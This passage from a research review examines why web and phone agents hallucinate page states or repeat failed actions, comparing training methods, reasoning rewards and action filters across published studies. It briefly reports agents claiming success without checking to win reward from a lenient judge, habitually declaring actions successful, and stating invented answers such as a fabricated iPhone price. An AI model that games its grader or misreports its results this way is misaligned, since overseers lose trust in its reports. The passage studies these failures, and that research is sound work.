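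One run that Yang and colleagues print closely resembles the invented booking form. The agent had to find the nearest five-star dentist to the zip code 98011. It typed "dentist" into a directory that was set to Quincy, Washington, and never changed the location. It filtered by rating and reported a dentist 0.2 miles away, with an address in zip code 98848. Its reasoning described Quincy as the 98011 area. The judge compared the answer with the screenshots and rejected it. A reward at the end of a run can thus penalise an agent for ignoring a field that was already filled in, provided the judge checks that field. In training, however, the verdict would count equally against every step, including the correct use of the rating filter.

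When a weaker judge, an untrained Qwen3-VL-8B, supplied the reward, the agent earned more reward in training but completed fewer tasks. An agent could earn reward from a lenient judge by claiming success without checking, but the experiment doesn't show what this agent learned to do.

Yang and colleagues sorted 100 failures that remained after practice. Blocked or broken websites caused 51, poor reasoning or forgotten requirements 27, and misread pages or misplaced clicks 13. The other 9 came from unclear tasks or mistakes by the judge. They give no matching count from before practice. The average run also shortened with practice, from 14.0 steps to 8.9, which could reflect less repetition, better routes, or both.

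WebRL offers a rough comparison of stuck runs, while OpAgent and OpenWebRL measure how practice affects task success. None of the three reports a hallucination rate before and after practice.

### Repeating a failed action, stage by stage

In *Don't Act Blindly*, Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2026) measured the error at each stage of training, although their agent practised on recordings instead of a live phone. They simulated a failed tap by showing the model the screen from before a recorded action, together with a history that listed the action as completed. The loop rate is the share of cases in which the model repeats the failed action, and the recovery rate is the share in which it chooses the right correction. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-VL-3B.

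| Training | Step success rate | Loop rate | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 31.2 | 30.0 | 35.0 |
| Imitation of successful steps | 42.6 | 30.4 | 29.7 |
| Imitation with 30% failed steps | 41.7 | 26.5 | 45.5 |
| Then reinforcement learning | 46.6 | 24.3 | 51.1 |

The first two rows compare the same model before and after imitation, which is close to a test of Lai and colleagues' diagnosis. Imitation made the model better at predicting recorded steps but didn't change the loop rate, so most of the looping must have been there already. The recovery rate fell by about five points. Both this drop and the gains from adding failures fit the explanation that the training data lacks mistakes.

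The model also had to write whether its last action had worked, and in the recordings of successful steps the answer was always yes. It may have recovered less often because it had learned to write "success" every time, which imitating actions alone wouldn't teach so directly. Some of the repeats may also have been sensible, since MIRAGE-Bench accepts one retry after a failure.

Reinforcement learning rewarded the right action, a good prediction of its effect, and a correct verdict on the previous action. Wrongly claiming that a failed action had worked was penalized four times as heavily as the opposite mistake. The reward applied to a single step, so the agent didn't face the credit assignment problem. Even so, the loop rate fell by only 2.2 points, less than it had when the researchers added failures to the imitation data. Scoring the verdict as well as the action barely changed the loop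 rate, which went from 25.5% to 25.4%, but it raised recovery from 44.9% to 48.1%.

In HalluClear, Jin and colleagues also rewarded the agent for matching recorded actions. Practice in a live app would be a harder test. Zhang and colleagues assume that a failed action leaves the screen unchanged, but a wrong tap often opens another page. Their complete procedure still raised success on AndroidWorld, a set of tasks on phone emulators, from 6.1% to 12.6%.

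### When reinforcement learning adds invented actions

The strongest opposing evidence comes from models that call software tools. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) gave models requests that require a particular tool, then withheld that tool. In one condition the model had no tools, and in the other it had an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. A model counted as hallucinating if it invented a tool, such as a clock function to tell the time in a village, or misused the irrelevant one. The table shows the hallucination rates for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, along with its reward on ordinary tool tasks.

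| Training | Hallucinates with no tool | Hallucinates with an irrelevant tool | Reward on tool tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Reinforcement learning without written reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Reinforcement learning with written reasoning | 90.2% | 100% | 0.45 |

The model became better at using tools but much worse at recognizing when they were missing. One possible reason is that the practice tasks rewarded calling a tool and seldom rewarded refusing to. That can't be the whole reason, because the error rates also rose when the researchers trained the model on school mathematics, which involved no tools.

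Yin and colleagues conclude that the written reasoning is more responsible than the reinforcement learning. The two versions used the same data and settings, which supports this conclusion. But the version with reasoning also learned far more, judging by its reward, so some of the gap could reflect how much the training changed the model. An instruction not to use unlisted tools lowered the rate only from 90.2% to 87.5%. Preference training lowered it to 55.8%, but also reduced the reward on ordinary tasks from 0.45 to 0.34.

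These tests involve a single response, and no website rejects the invented call. In live practice, a click on a missing search box would fail, and the agent would see the failure. The agent can learn from this only if its practice includes pages where the expected button is missing. It would also need some tasks where the right answer is that the site doesn't offer what the user wants. WebRL removes impossible tasks before practice begins, so its agent has little chance to learn to give that answer.

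### The leading models in 2026

Agents now complete most tasks on several tests that were difficult in 2024. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026), by Alibaba's MAI-UI team, compares the company's new agent with other leading models as of July 2026. The agent's training includes reinforcement learning in simulated environments and on more than 100 physical phones. The MobileWorld test uses simulated phone apps, and MobileWorld-Real uses real phones.

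| Agent | MobileWorld | MobileWorld-Real | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-UI-Agent | 82.1 | 92.2 | 73.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.5 | 84.7 | 71.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 70.1 | 85.4 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | – | – | 69.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | – | 86.2 | 65.3 |

Qwen-UI-Agent also completed 79.5% of the desktop tasks in OSWorld-Verified. But it completed 13.9% of the tasks in OSWorld-v2, which are longer, and only one other agent in the comparison did better.

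The MAI-UI team reviewed every failed run on real phones by Qwen 3.7 Plus, a general-purpose model that the team counts among the frontier models. The agent repeated ineffective actions in 11 failures (14.3%) and forgot what it had already done in 5 (6.5%). In another 19 (24.7%) it misread the screen, for example by mistaking the grey hint in an empty text box for typed text and repeatedly trying to delete it. These percentages are consistent with a total of 77 failures. Repeated actions and forgotten progress account for about a fifth of the failures, and adding all the misreadings brings the share to almost half.

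The error is much rarer as a share of all tasks. MobileWorld-Real alone has more than 400 tasks, so if the agent attempted each once, loops and forgotten progress ended fewer than 4% of its runs. This figure excludes loops that the agent escaped. In some cases of forgotten progress, the record may no longer have been in the input.

The team attributes these failures to a lack of practice on real phones, because simulated apps respond predictably and rarely require an agent to recover. The breakdown covers a single model, so it can't test that explanation.

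Zhang and colleagues' test of failed taps gives a more direct measure for two recent closed models. GPT-5.1 repeated the failed action in 11.0% of cases and Gemini 3 Flash in 15.0%. GPT-5.1 chose the right correction in only 21.9% of cases and Gemini 3 Flash in 37.0%, but both models were poor at hitting the right spot on the screen, which lowers this score even when they noticed the failure.

Leading models therefore still make the error, but none of these sources shows how often the best of them do. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes assumes its actions have worked but gives no rate, the benchmark scores count only completed tasks, and Alibaba's breakdown covers only failed runs.

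## Does written reasoning about the page and the history remove the error?

Many developers have an agent describe the page and its own earlier steps before it chooses an action. On the booking form, an agent that writes "The date field is empty and my last search failed" should be less likely to click Search again. Two results give this some support. Structured reasoning lowered the hallucination rate in HalluClear more than plain imitation did, and agents that first stated a switch's position learned to leave it alone when it was already set correctly.

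The training loss suggests why this might work. When a recorded response consists of reasoning c followed by an action a, the loss for the step has two parts:

L = −log π(c | task, page, history) − log π(a | c, task, page, history)

To lower the first part, the model has to predict a sentence about the page, but here too it can use a shortcut instead of reading the page. In the recordings, the date on the form almost always matches the date in the task, so the model can write "The date is set to 12 March" by copying the date from the task. It will then write the same sentence even when the date field is empty, and the sentence will make clicking Search look correct.

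Written reasoning helps only if it is accurate and the action depends on it. Early results showed little benefit. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Help Mobile GUI Agent?* (2025) used recorded phone steps to compare Gemini 2.0 Flash with a version that reasons before answering. Given only the task and the screen, the standard model chose the right action in 40.8% of cases and the reasoning version in 42.6%. Adding a list of previous actions raised these figures to 46.0% and 45.6%, so the list helped more than the reasoning did.

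### Rewarding the agent for mentioning its history

*History-Aware Reasoning for GUI Agents* is the most direct attempt to change how agents reason. It reports that agents reasoned about each screen as if it stood alone, although the prompt listed their earlier actions. This happened with every agent compared on the paper's own set of phone tasks, and also with Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which is far larger than the three-billion-parameter model the paper aimed to improve. The paper gives examples but doesn't count how often this happens. Because an agent can use its history without mentioning it, the examples don't necessarily show that the agents ignored their history when choosing what to do.

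They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B in four steps:

1. Imitation. The model learned from about 180,000 examples, including 58,000 steps with written reasoning and 100,000 one-sentence summaries of actions. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the teacher, wrote the reasoning and the summaries.
2. Correction guidelines. The model attempted recorded steps. For 15,000 that it got wrong, the teacher received the model's reasoning, its wrong action and the right one, and wrote up to three hints that were not supposed to give away the answer.
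3. First round of reinforcement learning. The model received each of these steps again, along with its earlier mistake and the hints. It had to explain the mistake, reason afresh and choose an action.
4. Second round. The researchers removed the hints and the earlier mistake, so the input looked as it would in use. They also mixed in 15,000 exercises in locating screen elements, because practice on task steps alone had made the model worse at that.

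The teacher also tended to ignore history, so the model may have learned this tendency, or had it reinforced, in the first step. The researchers attribute the tendency to the base model's own way of reasoning, but they don't compare the model's reasoning before and after imitation.

In both rounds, the reward for a task step was

R = F × (A + 0.2 M)

F is 1 if the answer has the required format and 0 otherwise. A measures how well the action matches the recorded one, with a maximum of 2 for an accurate click and 1 for other actions. M is 1 if the reasoning includes information from the list of earlier actions, as judged by the model Qwen3-235B-A22B, and 0 otherwise.

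The table shows step success rates. For the first three tests, the researchers also fine-tuned both models on the test's own training data. The last row comes from their set of tasks in Alipay, a Chinese payment app. Neither model had trained on those tasks.

| Test | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | With history-aware training |
|---|---|---|
| AITW (recorded phone tasks) | 65.4 | 70.2 |
| GUI-Odyssey (tasks across several phone apps) | 46.1 | 62.3 |
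| Mind2Web, unfamiliar websites | 37.6 | 41.2 |
| Alipay, ordering takeaway food | 51.2 | 82.8 |

Each takeaway task has about ten steps. The base model made at least one mistake in every task, while the trained model got every step right in 24.3% of them. These are large gains, but they come from the whole procedure, including the 180,000 extra examples. All four tests also use recorded pages, so the agent never faces a history of its own mistakes.

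Two other results give more evidence about the cause. The researchers trained two more copies of the same model after the imitation step, using ordinary reinforcement learning without the hints, the memory reward or the locating exercises. The first copy's reasoning still ignored the history. The second was trained with a prompt telling it to focus on its earlier steps, but its reasoning still made little use of the history, and it could score lower than the first.

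The shortcut explanation predicts the first result. If the current screen is usually enough to identify the recorded action, rewarding the model for matching that action does little to train it to use its history. The second result is a reason not to assume that a better prompt will fix the problem. The researchers argue that an agent should develop its own way of reasoning instead of having one imposed on it, but they don't test that explanation. The full method beat ordinary reinforcement learning on AITW and Mind2Web, but the two differed in three ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much the memory reward contributed.

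The main objection to that reward is that the judge checks whether the reasoning mentions the history, not whether the action depends on it. On the booking form, "I typed Lisbon and clicked Search, so now I will click Search" would earn the full memory reward.

Even with the small weight of 0.2, training can push the model hard towards mentioning its history on steps where doing so makes no difference to the action. Suppose all five attempts in a group correctly choose to go back, but only two mention the history. Their rewards are 1.2, 1.2, 1, 1 and 1. GRPO, the method used here, gives the first two an advantage of 1.22 and the other three −0.82, the same values they would get if two attempts had succeeded and three had failed.

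Researchers could test whether an agent's action depends on the history by changing an entry in the history and checking whether the action changes when it should. *History-Aware Reasoning for GUI Agents* reports no such test.

### Does the stated reasoning determine the action?

*Say One Thing, Do Another?* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the actions of three phone agents, AgentCPM-GUI, UI-TARS and GUI-Owl, matched their reasoning on three sets of recorded tasks. It counted two kinds of mismatch. In an execution gap, the reasoning supports the right action but the agent performs a wrong one. In a reasoning gap, the agent performs the right action although its reasoning supports a different one. Execution gaps were more common. Larger models had fewer mismatches overall, but even the largest had sizable execution gaps.

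Some of these gaps may not be real. The researchers gave the reasoning, along with the screen and the history, to another copy of AgentCPM-GUI to find out which action the reasoning pointed to. The copy needed the screen and the history to interpret phrases like "the button below", but they could also have helped it find the right action when the reasoning was vague. An action also had to match the recorded one in every detail, so a click that narrowly missed its target could count as an execution gap.

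Even perfect agreement between the reasoning and the action wouldn't show that the reasoning had any influence, since a model could choose an action first and then write a justification. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026), a paper on robots, distinguishes agreement from causation and notes that a test of causation has to alter the reasoning.

Two studies from October 2026 did this with language-model agents. In *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), the agents managed log files that could be locked or unlocked. In one test, the history gave a file's original state and then reported a single change, so the agent had to work out the current state. Without written reasoning, Qwen3-8B tended to follow the outdated state. It moved the currently locked file in 17 test pairs and the currently unlocked one in 4. When the researchers supplied the reasoning, the action depended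 strongly on it. An agent on the booking site faces a similar problem when the form started with one adult and the history shows a click on the plus sign.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes a harsher test, in which researchers took the prompt from one decision, added the beginning of the reasoning from another decision that had led to a different action, and made the model choose an action immediately. When the model was given the first 90% of the borrowed reasoning, its most likely action matched that reasoning in 68.9% of 396 cases. Even with only the first 10%, the model gave that action a much higher probability than the prompt's original action.

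This is good evidence that written reasoning can steer an action, but it can also mislead the model. The model usually followed the foreign reasoning even though it didn't fit the situation in the prompt. If an agent writes "The search worked" when the page shows an alert, that sentence may affect its next action more than the alert does. The test probably overstates this risk, because the model had no chance to notice the mismatch and correct itself.

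Training can make an agent less likely to follow false reasoning. *Agentic Critical Training* (2026) teaches an agent to judge which of two actions is better. The researchers inserted a plausible but false argument for the worse action into 400 decisions from ALFWorld, the text simulation of household tasks. The original model followed the false argument in 81.75% of cases and the trained model in 28.25%. The trained model still chose the better action in only 50.75% of cases, compared with 2.25% for the original. Ideally, an agent would follow its reasoning only when that reasoning fits the situation, so a high rate of following isn't a good sign by itself.

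Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator*, reward phone agents for both accuracy and agreement. Before reinforcement learning, they train the agent by imitation to go back or stop when something covers the part of the screen it needs, or when the instruction doesn't fit the screen. The reward for each step is then

r = λ R_action + (1 − λ) R_agreement

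where R_action compares the action with the recorded one, R_agreement uses fixed rules to compare it with the agent's reasoning, and λ sets the balance.

They also address groups in which every attempt earns the same reward, because the model normally learns nothing from them. During ordinary training, the share of attempts with an advantage close to zero rose from 14% to 48%. To fix this, they add two imaginary attempts to each group, one with a reward of 0 and one with a reward of 1. If five real attempts all score 0, the mean becomes 1/7 instead of 0, so all five fall below it and training discourages them.

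On screens with missing or conflicting evidence, the complete method raised the success rate from 13.88% to 80.21%, so training can teach an agent not to click when the evidence is missing. But the training included such screens, and much of the gain may come from learning to go back or stop rather than from the agreement reward. If an agent writes "The search worked, so I will choose a flight" and then tries to choose a flight, its action agrees perfectly with its reasoning even if the search failed.

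### When the reasoning misdescribes the page

*WebCoT* trains web agents to imitate three kinds of reasoning. The researchers started with runs by Llama-3.3-70B and produced the reasoning as follows:

- Reflection. They looked for runs in which the agent had returned to a page it had already seen, cut out the loop, and had GPT-4o-mini write a plan for each remaining step.
- Branching. The agent proposed several actions, and GPT-4o predicted what each would lead to and scored the results. The researchers turned this comparison into a paragraph of reasoning.
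- Rollback. They took a successful run and had the agent try a different action partway through. If that led it astray, they added an example in which the agent explains the mistake and goes back.

The table shows the percentage of tasks completed on two sets of live web tasks. Each row uses the training data from the row above and adds more.

| Training | WebVoyager | Mind2Web-Live |
|---|---|---|
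| None added | 24.7 | 5.7 |
| The agent's own successes, plus reflection | 31.8 | 17.0 |
| Then branching | 34.4 | 15.1 |
| Then rollback | 41.0 | 20.8 |

Rollback examples raised the WebVoyager score by 6.7 points, although they made up less than 1% of the text that GPT-4o-mini generated for the project. This fits the explanation that ordinary recordings lack mistakes. Cutting out loops removes mistakes from the data, and the rollback examples put some back, along with the right response to them.

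The benefit of the new wording is less clear. The researchers also trained the model on the same runs with the agent's original reasoning. Using the reflection data, the model scored 31.4% on WebVoyager with the original reasoning and 31.8% with the new plans, so the new plans added almost nothing there. When the branching data was included, the model scored lower with the original reasoning on WebVoyager (28.0% against 34.4%) but higher on Mind2Web-Live (20.8% against 15.1%).

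In the main version, only runs that had contained loops received the new plans. When the researchers added plans to every run, success fell from 31.8% to 19.2% on WebVoyager and from 17.0% to 9.4% on Mind2Web-Live. They frequently saw hallucinations in this variant and give two examples.

In one case, the agent had to find the price of the latest iPhone. The page listed several models and a trade-in offer but no phone prices. The agent wrote that the page gave a starting price of $799 for the iPhone 16 Pro with 128 GB of storage, and it reported this as its answer.

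The other is the click on element 11. The task was a calculation on the website WolframAlpha, and the page description contained only the page itself, two menus, a link and a sign-in button. The agent wrote that it had successfully entered the question in the input field and that the next step was to click the "Compute input button", number 11. The description contained neither the field nor the button. (The page may not have finished loading, but the agent still described things that were missing from its input.)

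In both cases the agent began by describing what "the current observation indicates", as advocates of written reasoning recommend, but the description was false.

The way the researchers produced the plans may explain this. GPT-4o-mini received the later pages of each run and had to write as though the action had not yet happened. A plan written in hindsight could therefore contain a price that appeared only two pages later, and a model that imitates such plans learns to state facts its current page doesn't show. However, the variant also contained far more planning text, and the researchers didn't test plans written without seeing the later pages. They also don't give a hallucination rate for either version.

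*GUI-Rise* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports another case in which teaching reasoning by imitation made a model less accurate. The researchers showed GPT-4o-mini the correct action for each recorded phone step and had it write reasoning for that step. A two-billion-parameter model trained to imitate both the reasoning and the action had a step success rate of 42.6% on AITW, compared with 67.2% for a model trained on actions alone. Adding reinforcement learning raised the first model's rate to 69.8%. The same kind of reinforcement learning without written reasoning gave 66.0%, so the reasoning helped only after the model had been trained to use it through reinforcement learning.

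### Summaries, selected screenshots and task records

Developers can also change the history that the agent receives. GUI-Rise replaces the list of earlier actions with a short summary that the agent rewrites at every step. *AnchorGUI* (Jin, Sun and colleagues, 2026) keeps a recent screenshot only if the agent's action on that screen had an unexpected result. *A Task-State Representation for Long-Horizon Mobile GUI Agents* adds a separate record of the task, its finished and remaining parts, and whether the last action worked. Choi and colleagues studied a different kind of memory, made up of screenshots from similar past tasks.

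Each row of the table compares a model with and without a method. The rows use different models and tests, so only the two figures within a row are comparable.

| Method | Test | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-Rise summaries | AITW | 69.8 | 71.1 |
| AnchorGUI, Qwen3-VL-8B | AndroidWorld | 43.7 | 57.3 |
| Task record, Qwen3.5-plus | MobileWorld | 43.0 | 55.0 |
| Task record, Qwen3.5-plus | AndroidWorld | 61.2 | 57.8 |
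| Task record, Kimi-k2.5 | MobileWorld | 49.0 | 58.0 |
| Task record, Kimi-k2.5 | AndroidWorld | 51.7 | 55.2 |
| Full screenshots from past tasks, GPT-5.4-mini | OSWorld | 18.3 | 20.4 |
| Selected crops from past tasks, GPT-5.4-mini | OSWorld | 18.3 | 27.2 |

GUI-Rise has the smallest gain, 1.3 points, and its reward for summaries added only 0.4 of that. If the agent's current action is right, the program gives the agent's new summary to the model at the next recorded step, and the model attempts that step several times. The summary's reward is the average score of those attempts. This comes closer to testing whether the history is useful than a check for mentions does. But the reward covers only the next step, so a summary gets no credit for keeping a web address that the agent will need ten steps later.

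In AnchorGUI, the model writes with each action what it expects to change on the screen. The same model then compares this prediction with the screens before and after the action and decides whether the result matches. For the last two steps, the program keeps the screenshot if the result was unexpected and only text if it wasn't. It reduces older steps to a short description of what changed. On the booking form, the agent would expect a list of flights after clicking Search, so the alert would count as unexpected.

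Adding the comparison and shortening older steps raised success from 43.7% to 55.3%. Selectively discarding screenshots then added two more percentage points. Success fell to 49.6% when the program kept the last eight steps in detail instead of the last two.

The researchers checked 535 of the model's comparisons by hand. Their published rates imply that about 128 steps had unexpected results and that the model missed only three. It also raised about 24 false alarms. A current model therefore seems to notice fairly easily that something has gone wrong when a program asks it directly and shows it both screens. This suggests that agents that overlook a failed click often have the ability to notice it but don't use it.

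However, the method misses mistakes whose results the agent predicted correctly. An agent that clicks the plus sign a second time expects the number of adults to rise from two to three. The number does rise, so the method counts the result as expected.

The separate task record works without further training, which again suggests that the models can use this information if they are given it. It helped both models on MobileWorld, where tasks are long and often involve several apps. On AndroidWorld's shorter tasks, it made Qwen3.5-plus slightly worse. The percentages are consistent with 116 tasks, so the drop amounts to four tasks. Removing the check on the last action turned that drop into a gain of three tasks, but on MobileWorld the same change lowered the score by seven points. If the record wrongly lists a step as finished, the agent bases its later decisions on that mistake.

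Choi and colleagues found that adding screenshots changes the kinds of errors an agent makes more than it reduces errors. With full screenshots from past tasks, the share of failures in which the agent misread the screen fell from 73.1% to 69.6%. But the share in which it failed to find a hidden menu or shortcut rose from 67.1% to 78.8%, and the share in which it missed its target rose from 27.5% to 36.1%. (One failure can count in several categories.) Cropping the screenshots to the area around the action barely reduced misreading, but the share fell to 32.3% when the researchers also restricted the search to examples relevant to the current part of the task and added examples of recovery. These screenshots came from other tasks, so we can't infer from this result how many screenshots of its own run an agent should keep.

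A program can also help the agent act on what it notices. In Zhang, Fang and colleagues' *WebRollback* (2026), the model judges the new page after every action and, if it finds a mistake, chooses an earlier page to return to. With Llama-3.3-70B, this raised success on WebVoyager from 38.1% to 44.3%. In the researchers' analysis, the share of runs that got into trouble requiring recovery fell from 19% to 7%. But the program goes back by reopening the earlier web address, which may not restore a half-completed form and can't cancel a payment or recall an email.

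### Accepting only actions that exist

The simplest safeguard doesn't depend on reasoning at all. Before carrying out an action, the program checks that its target is on the current list of elements. If the target is missing, the program can reject the action and tell the agent why. It can also prevent the model from naming such a target in the first place, by setting the probability of every unlisted action to zero and rescaling the rest:

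π′(a) = π(a) / Σ π(b)

where the sum runs over the actions b on the list.

Filtering out actions that the page doesn't offer removes invented elements almost by definition. Similarly, asking GPT-5-nano for a number from a list cut its invalid actions from 34% to 2%. But the remaining choice can still be a bad one. Suppose a used-car site has no search field, and the model gives a probability of 0.7 to typing in one, 0.2 to clicking "Sign in" and 0.1 to clicking "Shop", which is the right link. After the filter, "Sign in" has a probability of 0.67 and "Shop" 0.33, so the agent still clicks the wrong element two times out of three. The agent can at least learn from a rejection message that its plan doesn't fit the page, provided it takes notice of the message.

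The filter works less well for clicks specified by coordinates, because they don't identify an element. If the page has changed since the program listed its elements, the filter may also accept an element that is gone or reject a new one.

Like the mechanical check for counting errors, the filter would miss both errors on the booking site. A developer could add a rule against repeating an action that has just left the page unchanged. This rule would stop the third click on Search but not the second, because the first click changed the page by producing the alert. It would not stop the extra click on the plus sign, because every click there changes the page.

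The filter would catch one of the two hallucinations printed in *WebCoT*, the click on element 11. It would miss the invented iPhone price, because the agent's action there was to stop and give its answer, which is allowed on any page.
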